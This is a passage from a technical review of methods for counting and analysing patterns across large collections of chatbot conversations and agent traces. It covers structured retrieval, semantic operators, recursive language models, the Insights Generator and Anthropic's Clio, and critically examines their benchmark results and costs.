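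The World Cup scores are weak evidence for any of the systems, because a reasoning model given no documents got 71.2% right. Hotels is a cleaner test, since no model had seen its pages before, but it suits S-RAG unusually well. The researchers made the pages by having a model write up database records, so every page fits a schema that already existed.

The researchers consider a hand-made schema practical because theirs took only a few hours to make. That is reasonable if the schema's designer knows what people will ask. If an analyst's schema for WildChat has a "refused" column, the Canadian question takes one line of SQL. Without that column, the database can still select the Canadian conversations and pass them to ordinary retrieval, much as PROBE does. This hybrid scored 70.2% on the full FinanceBench, compared with 67.7% for vector retrieval alone. But the search for refusals would again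 be a top-*k* search, with the same limit on recall.

### A table of solar cells

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, ran a larger test with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystals to absorb light. The correct answers come from a table of 45,441 devices described in research papers. People compiled the records up to 2021, and a language model extracted the later ones. A 14-billion-parameter model answered each question using eight retrieved passages, either alone or with up to three SQL queries on the table. Each entry below gives the percentage of correct answers, first for papers from 2013–2021 and then for those from 2022–2026.

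| Question | Passages only | Passages and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one paper's best result | 40 / 63 | 70 / 80 |
| List the papers that qualify | 0 / 0 | 60 / 44 |
| Find the maximum | 0 / 0 | 67 / 59 |
| Count the papers that qualify | 0 / 0 | 40 / 42 |
| Find the median | 22 / 10 | 73 / 77 |
| Compare two groups | 8 / 8 | 14 / 10 |
| Measure a trend | 11 / 6 | 5 / 6 |

The passages column shows scores for a search that combines keywords and embeddings. Three other kinds of text search also scored zero on lists, maximums and counts.

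Those zeros somewhat exaggerate the weakness of text search. The researchers had the full text of only 5,491 papers and the abstracts of most others, so the searchable text often lacked the details in the table. They also gave no credit for a count that was off by one.

The SQL scores measure how well a model queries a table, but they are almost no guide to how well it can build one. The correct answers come from the same table that the model queried, so an efficiency copied wrongly from a paper would be wrong in both places and would not lower the score. Even with a table that was correct by definition, the model got fewer than half the counts right.

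Han and colleagues blame the trend scores on their database, SQLite, which has no built-in median function, though an engineer could easily add one. The questions asked for the change in a median, and the model used averages instead. The missing function can't be the whole explanation, because the model got about three-quarters of the plain median questions right with the same database.

Small errors also matter much more in trend questions. Suppose the median efficiency rises from 15.0% to 16.0%, while the averages are 14.5% and 15.9%. Each average is within 5% of the median, which was close enough for a median question. But the averages give a rise of 1.4 points instead of 1.0, an error of 40%, and the limit for a trend question was 25%. An analyst comparing two months of conversations has the same problem, because a small error in each total can cause a large error in the difference.

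### Searching until nothing is missing

*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* makes the case against building the table first. It argues that filling in a table is expensive, that the contents are often poor, and that a fixed list of fields excludes conditions nobody foresaw. Its benchmark, AGGBench, instead requires a system to "find all" the entities that qualify. For a query *q* about entities of type *T* in a collection *C*,

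Ans(*q*, *C*) = every entity of type *T* in *C* that meets all the conditions in *q*

An entity meets a condition only if the text explicitly supports it, so outside knowledge doesn't count. The answer to "how many?" is the number of entities that qualify.

The benchmark has 362 queries about 45 research papers. An example is how many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering. Of the queries, 100 have one condition and the rest combine two or three, usually with "or". No answer has more than 29 entities. An expanded version has fewer queries and adds unrelated documents to make the search harder. Only 1.09% of its passages are relevant.

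They also built DFA (disambiguation, filtering and aggregation), a system that first asks the user to clarify anything ambiguous, because one interpretation can give a total several times larger than another. In one of their examples, a collection has 11 "high-impact" authors by one definition and 43 by another.

DFA then narrows the collection with a series of exact and fuzzy text searches. It saves the remaining passages after each search, so if a search removes too many, DFA can go back to an earlier set and try a looser search. Finally, a model reads the remaining passages in batches, lists the entities that qualify, and merges duplicates.

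For the Canadian question, DFA might start by clarifying whether a partial refusal counts. It could then search for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" and have a model check the matches. This works better for refusals, which chatbots tend to word alike, than for the money worries in the earlier example, where one person writes "can't afford" and another asks for the cheapest way to feed four people.

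On the original papers, DFA's recall was 0.623, compared with 0.096 for the best competing method. In the expanded version, it was 0.211, compared with 0.092. Those runs used GPT-4o mini. Switching to Gemini 3 Flash raised DFA's recall in the expanded version to 0.490, so it still missed about half the evidence, although it is designed to find all of it.

Better recall didn't always produce better counts. In the expanded version, DFA's counts were off by 3.2 on average, while ordinary retrieval was off by only 2.3 despite a recall of 0.008. More than half of the original 362 answers are five or less, so a low guess is rarely far off. Using Gemini more than doubled DFA's recall but only reduced its average error to 2.9, which suggests that DFA also counted many entities that didn't qualify.

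The argument against schemas is stronger than the evidence for it. The main example is the query "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" DFA answered it correctly by searching for words such as "legal" and "law". HippoRAG, which extracts a network of entities and relationships in advance, failed because the legal domain wasn't among the concepts it had stored. But HippoRAG doesn't use an SQL table, and the researchers didn't test S-RAG. HippoRAG also had the lowest average relative error in the expanded version. S-RAG's poor result on FinanceBench with its inferred schema supports their argument better.

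*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact counting without needing a schema. An agent writes text patterns that divide the collection into named sets of documents. It can combine or subtract the sets and extract values from them, and code does the arithmetic. After each step, the system reports possible mistakes, such as excluded documents that contain a key word from the question.

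On the 350 hotel pages, this scored 56.0 with no preparation and 62.4 with a light index, compared with 46.6 for S-RAG with an inferred schema. On a smaller set of 50 pages, it scored 71.7, which fell to 38.4 when the researchers removed the agent's ability to store sets as exact intermediate results. But hotel pages contain many details that a pattern can pick out, such as prices and ratings. As Hasson and colleagues point out, the sets are complete only for the patterns the agent wrote. A pattern for refusals that misses "I'd rather not help with that" gives an exact count of the replies it matches but leaves out some refusals.

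### Labelling when the question arrives

Semantic operators are a compromise between these approaches. The data stays in a database, but some query steps have a condition written in plain language, which a model applies when the query runs. *Semantic Operators* (2024) defines a set of these operators and implements them in a system called LOTUS. The paper also specifies an accurate but often slow reference method for each operator.

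| Operator | What the model does | Reference method |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Decides whether a row meets a condition | One call per row |
| Map | Writes a new value for each row | One call per row |
| Join | Decides whether two rows match | One call per pair of rows |
| Group by | Proposes groups and assigns each row to one | Two passes over the rows |
| Aggregate | Combines many texts into one | Batches, then batches of the results |

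The Canadian question becomes four steps:

1. Keep the conversations whose country is Canada (an ordinary filter).
2. Keep those in which "the chatbot refuses at least part of what the user asked for" (a semantic filter).
3. Write down the main topic of each (a semantic map).
4. Count the conversations per topic (ordinary code).

Suppose 5,000 conversations come from Canada and 250 of them include a refusal. The semantic filter needs 5,000 model calls and the map needs 250. Running the map before the filter would give the same answer but require 10,000 calls.

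The last step should not use the aggregate operator, despite its name. That operator has a model merge texts, which is useful for writing an overview of the refusals, but using it to count would bring back the errors that models made on Oolong.

Joins can recover links between conversations that are lost when each is summarized separately, such as a user returning with the same request after a refusal. But comparing every pair of conversations in WildChat-AQA would take about 16.6 billion calls. An ordinary condition requiring both conversations to come from the same user would remove nearly all of these.

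Operators that handle one row at a time are already in commercial use. Hui and colleagues note that Google BigQuery and Databricks both let analysts call a language model from SQL.

### Letting a cheap model do most of the work

LOTUS speeds up a filter by using a small model to decide the easy cases. The small model scores how likely each row is to meet the condition. The large model then labels a sample of rows, and LOTUS uses these labels to choose two cut-off scores. It accepts rows above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and sends only the rows in between to the large model.

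The user sets targets for recall and for precision, which is the share of accepted rows that should have been accepted. In the paper's tests, both targets were 0.9, with a 20% chance of missing them. For a filter that accepts rows when *n* of them truly qualify,

number accepted = *n* × recall ÷ precision

If both targets are met, the count is therefore between 0.90*n* and 1.11*n*. That is accurate enough for many rankings, but the counts for two months with the same true total could differ by almost a fifth, which an analyst might mistake for a trend. The guarantee is also only relative to the large model's judgements, so it doesn't cover that model's label errors.

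The gains vary a lot with the task. On a fact-checking test, the optimised program was 1.7 times as fast as the plain one and 99.8% as accurate. The largest gain, a factor of 1,000, was on a task that involved choosing labels for biomedical reports from a very long list.

### What a full pass costs

One pass over WildChat-AQA takes about 208 million tokens, which would cost $208 at a price of $1 per million tokens. In the 2026 tests by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.69 for each Oolong question with a 128,000-token prompt, or about $5.40 per million prompt tokens, including the cost of the output. At that rate, a full pass costs about $1,100. The actual cost depends on how much the model writes about each conversation, and the instructions add some tokens to every call.

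At the same rate, reading the 5,000 Canadian conversations would cost about $31, and reading the 350 hotel pages about $1. The summaries of the whole WildChat-AQA collection total only 3.9 million tokens and would cost about $21 to read, but they probably don't mention refusals.

For a one-off study, $1,100 is affordable, and a single pass can fill in several columns. But that price is too high for someone still experimenting with the wording of a question. A company with a hundred million conversations of the same length would pay about $600,000 per pass, so it would need to sample.

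A cheap model can make a small sample more informative. Kang describes a standard statistical method called a control variate. The large model labels a random sample, while the small model labels everything. The estimate is

*m* + *c*(*t* − *τ*)

where *m* is the large model's rate in the sample, *t* is the small model's rate in the sample, and *τ* is the small model's rate in the whole collection. Suppose the large model finds refusals in 7% of the sample, while the small model finds them in 8% of the sample and 6% of the collection. The sample evidently has more refusals than usual. With *c* = −1, the estimate is 7 − (8 − 6) = 5%.

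The small model can be inaccurate as long as its labels correlate with the large model's. With the best choice of *c*, the variance is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is that correlation. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so the large model needs to label only about a fifth as many conversations for the same precision.

*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that goes further and doesn't use the large model when a question arrives. It applies the metadata filters exactly, draws up to 1,000 of the remaining records at random, and scores them with a small classifier. It then converts each score into a probability, using what it has already learned from the large model's past decisions, and multiplies the average probability by the exact number of remaining records. In a test of 112 estimates, 99% took less than four seconds. For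 a set of more than 500,000 records, having the large model judge every one would cost about 1,100 times as much.

The estimates have wide margins of error. In an illustrative example, the system estimates that 2,000 of 50,000 patients meet a condition, with a 90% interval from 418 to 2,808. Most of that width accounts for possible systematic errors by the classifier on a new condition, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. On customers left out of the fitting, the intervals contained the large model's count 92% of the time, but the estimates were about 15% too high overall. That is accurate enough to decide whether a question is worth a full pass, but not to tell whether refusals rose by 10%.

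### From a plain question to a pipeline

Someone still has to choose the operators and their order. *Bridge the Last-Mile Gap to Semantic Analytics* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called NL2Pipe. It first matches the words of the question to the data, so it would find "Canada" in the country column and no column for refusals. A model then writes a plan in plain language, and another model call translates it into code for LOTUS or one of two similar systems, Palimpzest and Nirvana. Writing the program costs about $0.013 per question, excluding the cost of running it.

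On HybridQA, whose questions require both a table and text, the programs NL2Pipe wrote for Palimpzest gave exactly the right answer 59.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for hand-written templates and 6.7% for programs written with a single request to a model. But most of the test questions were about a particular fact or a calculation from a few passages. One question was how often a town's folk festival takes place, where the town had to be identified from a table of populations. The results are therefore only weak evidence that NL2Pipe could write a good program for counting over thousands of conversations.

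Another obstacle is that NL2Pipe's plans use only semantic filters, joins and aggregates, so a plan for the Canadian question would probably end with a model tallying the topics from text. An analyst would benefit from reading the plan before running it, since a mistake in a one-cent program could waste a $1,100 pass.

### Hotel pages and conversations

S-RAG relies on every document describing the same kind of thing. Every hotel has a city and a guest rating, but a conversation about fixing a Python script and one about writing to a landlord have little in common beyond their metadata. A sample of 12 can also easily miss whole topics in such a varied collection. Medicine makes up 2.6% of WildChat-AQA, so there is a 73% chance that 12 random conversations include none about medicine.

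S-RAG's instructions would also need changing. They tell the model to keep only fields whose values it can extract from every document without inferring them, which rules out topic, mood and refusals. They also discourage fields that hold a list and suggest a yes-or-no column for each possible value instead. A WildChat-AQA conversation can have up to three topics, so topic would need 28 of these columns. That is manageable, but adding a column for each of the 14,482 keyword categories is not.

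Empty cells are also harder to interpret in a table built from conversations. A hotel probably doesn't have a pool if its page doesn't mention one, but we learn nothing about a user's finances if they don't mention money. We can use the table to count the conversations that mention money worries, but not the users who have them.

WildChat-AQA shows that a schema for conversations is possible, at least for subject matter. But its makers had to use the whole collection to find the topics, and they discarded the conversations that didn't fit. For other properties, a company could start with a small table and add columns as questions come in. *Structure-then-Query* (Lin, 2026) describes AnnoIndex, a system that does this. It builds an initial schema and fills it in with a small model. If a question needs a missing field, the system filters by the existing columns, then tries text patterns, a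 small model and finally a large one on the documents that remain. It saves the new values for later questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.87 across three collections.

Saving the values saves computation when a question is repeated, but the resulting column is incomplete. After the Canadian question, the "refused" column would have values only for conversations from Canada. If someone then asked about France, the system would need to treat the blanks as unchecked conversations. Otherwise, it would report that the chatbot had never refused anyone there.

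## Letting the model write the procedure: recursive language models and investigating agents

In NL2Pipe, a model plans the analysis but can use only a few ready-made operators. A recursive language model instead writes an ordinary program for each question, and the program can call a language model on any piece of the text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the method for prompts too long for a model to read at once. The method also suits aggregate questions, because the program can label full transcripts after the question arrives, so it doesn't depend on what an earlier summary included.

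### A program for 1,000 conversations

The system puts the whole collection into a variable in a Python session, which keeps its variables from one step to the next. The main model doesn't receive the collection. It gets the question, the length of the text, a short prefix and instructions for reading more. The procedure is:

```
store the collection in a variable
history = its length, a short prefix, instructions
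repeat:
    code = main model's reply to history
    run code (it may call a model on any piece of the text)
    add code and the start of its printed output to history
until code has set the variable Final
return Final
```

Only the start of the printed output goes into the history, so conversations don't fill up the main model's context window.

Suppose 1,000 conversations come from March and April, and the question is in which month users were more likely to complain about a wrong answer. At WildChat-AQA's average length, they come to about 1.1 million tokens, four times what GPT-5 can take in. A good run might go like this:

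1. The main model prints two conversations and finds that each starts with a date.
2. It writes a loop that cuts the collection into 50 batches of 20. For each batch, the loop asks a cheaper model to list the conversations by number, with "yes" beside those in which the user says an answer was wrong. The code stores these labels.
3. The code counts the labels and finds 999, so it reruns the batch that came back one short.
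4. It groups the labels by month. March has 36 complaints in 400 conversations (9%) and April has 42 in 600 (7%).
5. It sets Final to "March".

The cheaper model read everything, the main model read a few thousand tokens, and neither had to keep a tally. But the main model had to infer from the question that the program should compare shares. A program that compared the raw counts, 36 and 42, would run without an error and return the wrong answer, "April".

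The wording of the request in step 2 matters too. If the loop asked "How many of these conversations include a complaint?", the cheaper model would be counting again. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) found that recursive models made this mistake in failed runs, handing large counts to a second model that counted unreliably. The original instructions may encourage this, because two of their worked examples end by giving a model all the partial answers to combine. One of these examples also has a model summarise each section beforehand, without telling it the question.

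### Results with GPT-5

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the program. They tested this setup on 50 Oolong questions with prompts of 131,000 tokens. All 50 questions came from one dataset, in which the model has to sort trivia questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number.

They also wrote Oolong-Pairs, a set of 20 harder questions about the same kind of data. The answer to each is a list of all pairs of users who meet a condition, such as both having asked about a place or a number. The score is F1.

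One of the competing methods was compaction, in which an agent reads until its context window is full, replaces what it has read with a summary, and continues. Another, CodeAct, could run code and call a model, but had the whole text in its prompt. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question. "Depth" is the number of levels of model calls allowed. At depth 0 the program can't call a model, at depth 1 it can, and at depth 2 the models it calls can write programs of their own.

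| System | Oolong | Cost | Oolong-Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Compaction | 46.0 | $0.13 | 0.1 | $0.13 |
| CodeAct with calls | 40.0 | $0.85 | 28.4 | $1.11 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

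On Oolong, depth 1 beat GPT-5 alone by 12 points, or about six of the 50 questions, at three times the cost. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The model calls seem to be essential, since without them the program had to rely on keywords and did worse than GPT-5 alone. The two extra levels together raised the score by the equivalent of one question.

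The compaction scores are hard to interpret because both sets of prompts fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so the agent may never have needed to summarise anything. The costs also suggest this. Compaction cost nearly as much as having GPT-5 read the full text, even though the researchers assigned the summarising to GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model.

A better test of compaction in the same paper used questions about 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. Compaction scored 70.5 at $0.57 per question, and the recursive model scored 91.3 at $0.99. But each question depends on only a few of the documents, so a summary can leave out nearly everything else. The paper doesn't test compaction on aggregate questions over collections that large.

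### Why pairs are hard for compaction

Compaction works if the agent can tell, while reading, which details it can drop. With pairs, that depends on text it hasn't reached yet. Suppose an analyst wants every pair of users who sent the same prompt. After reading half the conversations, the agent has no way of knowing which prompts will turn up again, so a safe summary would have to include all of them. A collection of *n* conversations also has

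*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 conversations. A program can hold every prompt in a variable and look for matches without a model reading any of them.

Oolong-Pairs is easier than that. To find the pairs in which both users asked about a place or a number, a system needs only one yes-or-no label per user, and a summary could store those labels in a short table. The answer, however, grows with the square of the number of users. In one run that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe, the text had 787 trivia questions and the program found 131 users who met the condition. They form 8,515 pairs, which would take roughly 70,000 tokens to write out, about twice the length of the input. GPT-5 alone and the compaction agent have to write such a list themselves. A recursive model can build it in code with two nested loops and return the variable. In this run, the code took a few milliseconds.

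The near-zero scores for GPT-5 alone and compaction are therefore probably due more to trouble writing the answer than to forgetting. This would also explain how depth 0 scored 43.9 without being able to call a model on the text.

Labelling errors affect pairs more than a simple count, because a pair is right only if both users are. A system that finds 90% of the right users and no wrong ones finds 0.9², or 81%, of the right pairs. The score of 76.0 at depth 3 is roughly what a system would get with 87% precision and recall for individual users.

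### Other models and deeper recursion

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The Oolong questions came from the same dataset, but the prompts were at most half as long.

| Model | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's score of zero is misleading because it gave its answers inside long explanations instead of in the required format. The rise to 42.1 is therefore poor evidence that recursion helped it count.

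Kimi's results count more against the method, because Kimi did best when it simply read the prompt. Some of its losses also came from formatting errors. In one 20-minute run, it worked out a count of 5 but returned the line of code for printing the answer instead of the number.

Wang concludes that a second level of recursion makes models overthink. But the experiment ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, so Kimi's drop from depth 1 to depth 2 amounts to one question and DeepSeek's to less than two. The original paper, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, has stronger evidence. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 48.0 on the 50 Oolong questions at depth 1, 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which the models it calls then repeat. GPT-5 wrote cleaner code, and extra depth didn't hurt its performance.

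Deeper recursion seems unlikely to help with a count over conversations, because each conversation needs only one label and a model deciding whether a user complained has no subtask to delegate. On an even simpler task, finding one planted number in a long text, recursion to depth 2 lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 100% to 70% and increased its running time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and argues that recursive calls add only marginal gains on long prompts. In its alternative, the model makes no such calls and revises its own program using signs of its own uncertainty, which sometimes did better in less time. But GPT-5's score on Oolong fell from 56 to 36 without calls. This suggests that the argument doesn't hold for every system on that benchmark, where code alone can't judge what most of the questions mean.

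*Recursive Agent Harnesses* later gave the called models their own files, search and code. Its main agent writes a script that starts many of these smaller agents in parallel. On 199 Oolong-synth questions, a GPT-5 coding agent scored 71.8, a recursive model scored 64.4 and this system scored 81.4. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored 89.8.

Those are the best of these results, but the researchers didn't measure their cost. The system was also relatively weak at giving totals. With GPT-5, it scored 69.3 on questions with numeric answers and at least 86 when the answer was a label, a user or a comparison. Part of that gap comes from Oolong's steep penalty for small errors. On prompts of a million tokens, its overall score was 53.3, but that is based on only about 15 questions.

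Smaller models struggle to do this at all. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Oolong's *Critical Role* transcripts. The model scored 7.7 out of 100 as a recursive model and 13.2 in a system that splits the work into finer steps. That system also used 12.9 times as many tokens on average across the paper's four benchmarks. It relied on worked examples from people, and scores dropped by an average of 70% without them.

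### Runs that go wrong

The average cost is a poor guide to what one question will cost, because costs vary widely between runs. On Oolong, the average was $0.43 at depth 1 (standard deviation $0.85) and $1.10 at depth 2 (standard deviation $3.25). The median run cost less than having GPT-5 read the prompt, so a few very expensive runs pulled the average up.

In the run with 131 users, for example, Qwen3-Coder had the complete list of pairs in a variable after its first step and tried to return it, but the system didn't accept the attempt. The model then checked its work and rebuilt the list with new calls, repeating this five times. When the system prompted it for an answer, it wrote one from scratch instead of using the original list, and got it wrong. The run cost $1.12.

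In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to compare two labels over 3,182 trivia questions. Its program labelled only the first 1,000. The comparison was correct, but an analyst who didn't read the code would assume it covered all the questions. Labelling a random 1,000 would have been a sensible way to save money. But if the texts were conversations in date order, the first 1,000 would all come from the earliest weeks.

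A limit on time or spending prevents the worst bills, but it can also stop a count halfway. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) instead restricts the model's program to a fixed set of tested steps, such as split, map, filter and reduce, which sets the maximum number of calls before the run starts. The model has less freedom in what it can write, and the result is close to the semantic operators described earlier.

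None of these controls affect the labels. In the example with March and April, suppose the cheaper model treats "that's not what I meant" as a complaint about a wrong answer. The loop still covers all 1,000 conversations and the division is still exact, so rereading the code won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to label a random sample of the conversations by hand and compare those labels with the model's.

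### When nobody has named a category

Every question so far has specified what to count. A product team is just as likely to ask what is going wrong in its transcripts. Someone then has to come up with possible problems before anyone can count them, usually by reading a few transcripts and guessing.

In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) built a system that separates guessing from counting. It analyzes agent traces rather than chats. A trace records an AI agent's work on a task, including its reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned.

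A coordinating agent sends out "scouts", which typically look at 50 to 200 traces and propose patterns. The coordinator gives each of the most promising patterns to an "investigator", which tests it on the full collection or a large part of it. A cheaper model labels the traces one at a time, and the investigator uses code to count the labels and compare groups, such as failed and successful runs. The investigator then marks the pattern as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and supplies a count and at least eight quotations. The coordinator can send out more scouts or investigators before it writes the final report.

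The labels go into a shared table, so later investigators can reuse a column instead of generating it again. This is similar to AnnoIndex, except that agents choose the columns.

One finding came from 250 traces of an agent answering expert-level exam questions. Among the 112 runs that used Python and got the answer wrong, 94 (84%) had code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. In 19 runs the agent cross-checked its result but never caught the problem. A keyword search would have trouble finding this pattern because the traces contain no error message.

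### How useful were the reports?

The researchers compared the Insights Generator with four other systems on three collections of 236 to 296 traces. Claude Opus 4.6 judged which of two reports would be more useful to an engineer. Averaged over two of the collections, the Insights Generator won 76.0% of its comparisons. A version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came second with 60.7%. It had the same division into scouts and investigators but no shared table. A recursive language model won 10.7%. GPT-5.4 ranked the systems in nearly the same order on these two collections.

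The win rates may partly reflect the judges' preference for longer lists. A separate check, also by a model, found that about 82% of the findings from all systems were fully supported by the traces they cited. When the researchers removed the unsupported findings from some of the Insights Generator's reports, the judges preferred the unfiltered version in 13 of 16 comparisons. One stripped-down version of the system scored higher than the full one on a rubric for individual findings, although 18.2% of its findings cited traces that didn't exist.

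In a more practical test, 12 software engineers spent up to 90 minutes improving an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six had a report from the Insights Generator and six had one from the Claude Code system, and neither group knew which. On new tasks, the first group's agents succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the second group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016), but everyone in a group read the same report, so the result is stronger evidence about those two reports than about the systems that produced them.

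The paper also gives the unmodified agent's score as 27.0%, which would make the first group's gain 30.4 points. That gain is less certain, because the engineers' versions ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the paper isn't clear about which model produced the 27.0%.

On a harder set of office tasks, with eight engineers per group, the scores were 20.5% and 18.4%, compared with 19.4% for the unmodified agent. When 12 experts rated findings one at a time, the two systems scored almost the same, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, with the Insights Generator slightly lower on correctness.

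Manglik and colleagues also had a coding agent make the improvements, to test whether it needed a report. On the spreadsheet tasks, the improved agent scored 87.9% when the coding agent had the Insights Generator's reports and 82.8% when it had only the raw traces. On the office tasks, the unmodified agent solved about 31 of 144. With reports, the improved agent solved 42 in the best round, but only 28 in the round the researchers selected using validation tasks. With raw traces alone, it solved 39 in both cases. Each result comes from a single trial, so it isn't clear whether the reports were better than the raw traces.

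### What the evidence in a report is worth

The Insights Generator's reports are much easier to check than a prose summary. In two of the collections, all 951 cited traces existed, and every figure the researchers could recompute from recorded facts was right. The quotations were less reliable, with only 62.0% matching the trace word for word in one collection and 41.2% in the other. The researchers treat the rest as paraphrases but couldn't confirm that.

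The audit could check only the denominator of the 84% figure, the 112 wrong runs that used Python, because that count comes from the records. A model judged that the mathematics was wrong in 94 of those runs, and the audit couldn't verify that judgement.

An analysis cost $44 on average, with a range of $12 to $82, compared with about $8 for the recursive model. On the long traces from the office tasks, it cost about $174. With a cap of $10 or $25 there, the money ran out before the coordinator had sent out any investigators. The resulting reports contained only patterns that scouts had noticed in samples, and 16% to 18% of the traces they cited didn't exist. Switching to a cheaper model worked better than capping the budget. With GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, a report cost $8 to $19, and the judges preferred it to the Opus version on all three collections.

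Even a properly tested pattern can be a coincidence if the system has tried enough of them. Suppose investigators test 40 unrelated patterns, none of them real, and accept any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They should expect to confirm two, and the probability of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

The published instructions tell investigators to use at least 20 traces per comparison and to repeat the closest comparisons on different samples. The instructions include no correction for the number of patterns tried, and they tell the coordinator to keep going until it runs out of credible leads.

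The division of labour helps less than it appears to, because the full collection includes the traces that gave the scouts the idea. Suppose half of 300 traces are failures, and a habit unrelated to failure occurs in 30% of all the traces. By chance, the scouts' sample of 100 has the habit in 20 of 50 failures and 10 of 50 successes. The other 200 traces have it in 30 of 100 failures and 30 of 100 successes. An investigator who counts all 300 finds the habit in 33% of failures and 27% of successes, but that difference comes entirely from the scouts' sample.

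This would be harder to control with chatbot conversations. Nearly every trace in these tests was marked as a pass or a fail, so investigators had one obvious comparison to make. Conversations have no such mark, so an agent could keep comparing months, countries, languages or topics until it found a difference. But a company with millions of conversations has enough data to keep the two steps separate, for instance by letting scouts read only conversations from March and investigators only those from April.

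## Anthropic's Clio: grouping a million conversations without reading them

The Insights Generator looks for unnamed problems in a few hundred agent traces. Anthropic built Clio to find unexpected patterns in millions of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation, then the system groups similar summaries and shows analysts only a description of each group and its size (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most research on it uses the old name.

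### Following one conversation

One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat. A user asks, in rough English, how to use less of a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio processes the conversation in six steps:

1. It extracts facets. A facet is the answer to one question about a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku) reads the transcript and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences, leaving out personal details and proper nouns. In this case, it answers that the user wants code or guidance for reducing processor use during fine-tuning.
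2. An embedding model turns that answer into a list of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called *k*-means puts the conversation in a group with similar requests.
4. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description. It names this group "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".
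5. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each group to one category, and renames the category to fit what it now contains. The example ends up under "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", which is itself under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".
6. An analyst explores the groups as a map or a tree, and can colour them by another facet, such as language or the share of requests Claude refused.

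The top category is so broad that it also contains a WildChat conversation about which everyday concepts are "epistemologically real" but not metaphysically real. An analyst who saw only its size would learn very little about what people wanted. The lower-level categories are more informative, but their sizes depend heavily on how *k*-means divides the conversations.

### How the grouping affects the counts

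*k*-means starts with *k* points, called centres, among the embeddings. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make

Σ ‖*e* − *c*‖²

as small as possible, where *e* is a conversation's embedding, *c* is the centre of its group, and the sum covers every conversation.

Suppose each embedding were a single number, with three summaries about bread at 1, 2 and 3, and three about rent at 10, 11 and 12. With *k* = 2, the algorithm puts the three bread summaries in one group and the three rent summaries in the other. With *k* = 3, it has to split one of these groups, for example by putting the bread summaries at 1 and 2 in one group and the one at 3 in another. Rent is now the largest group, although the conversations haven't changed.

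The hierarchy can reunite the two bread groups, but only if Claude assigns both to the same category. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuous spread rather than separate clusters, so there is often no natural boundary between groups. They adjust *k* to the size of the collection and don't publish the values.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that small differences in wording between summaries can split one topic across several groups, and that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. To measure how common something is, it recommends having Claude choose from fixed categories, then using the open-ended groups to see what each category contains.

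When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations, compared with 6.7% in Zhao and colleagues' English sample of WildChat. The samples differ, but part of the gap probably comes from what each method counts as coding.

### Common uses and over-represented topics

Clio is well suited to finding out what people broadly use a chatbot for. Tamkin and colleagues ran it on a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in October 2024, excluding business customers. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the work, adds that more than 7% were about teaching and learning and nearly 6% about business strategy and operations. The thousands of smaller groups included dream interpretation, crossword hints, and counting the r's in "strawberry", a category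 few analysts would have thought to list.

Clio can also combine facets. To find topics that are unusually common in Japanese, Tamkin and colleagues calculated

over-representation = (Japanese share of the group) ÷ (Japanese share of all conversations)

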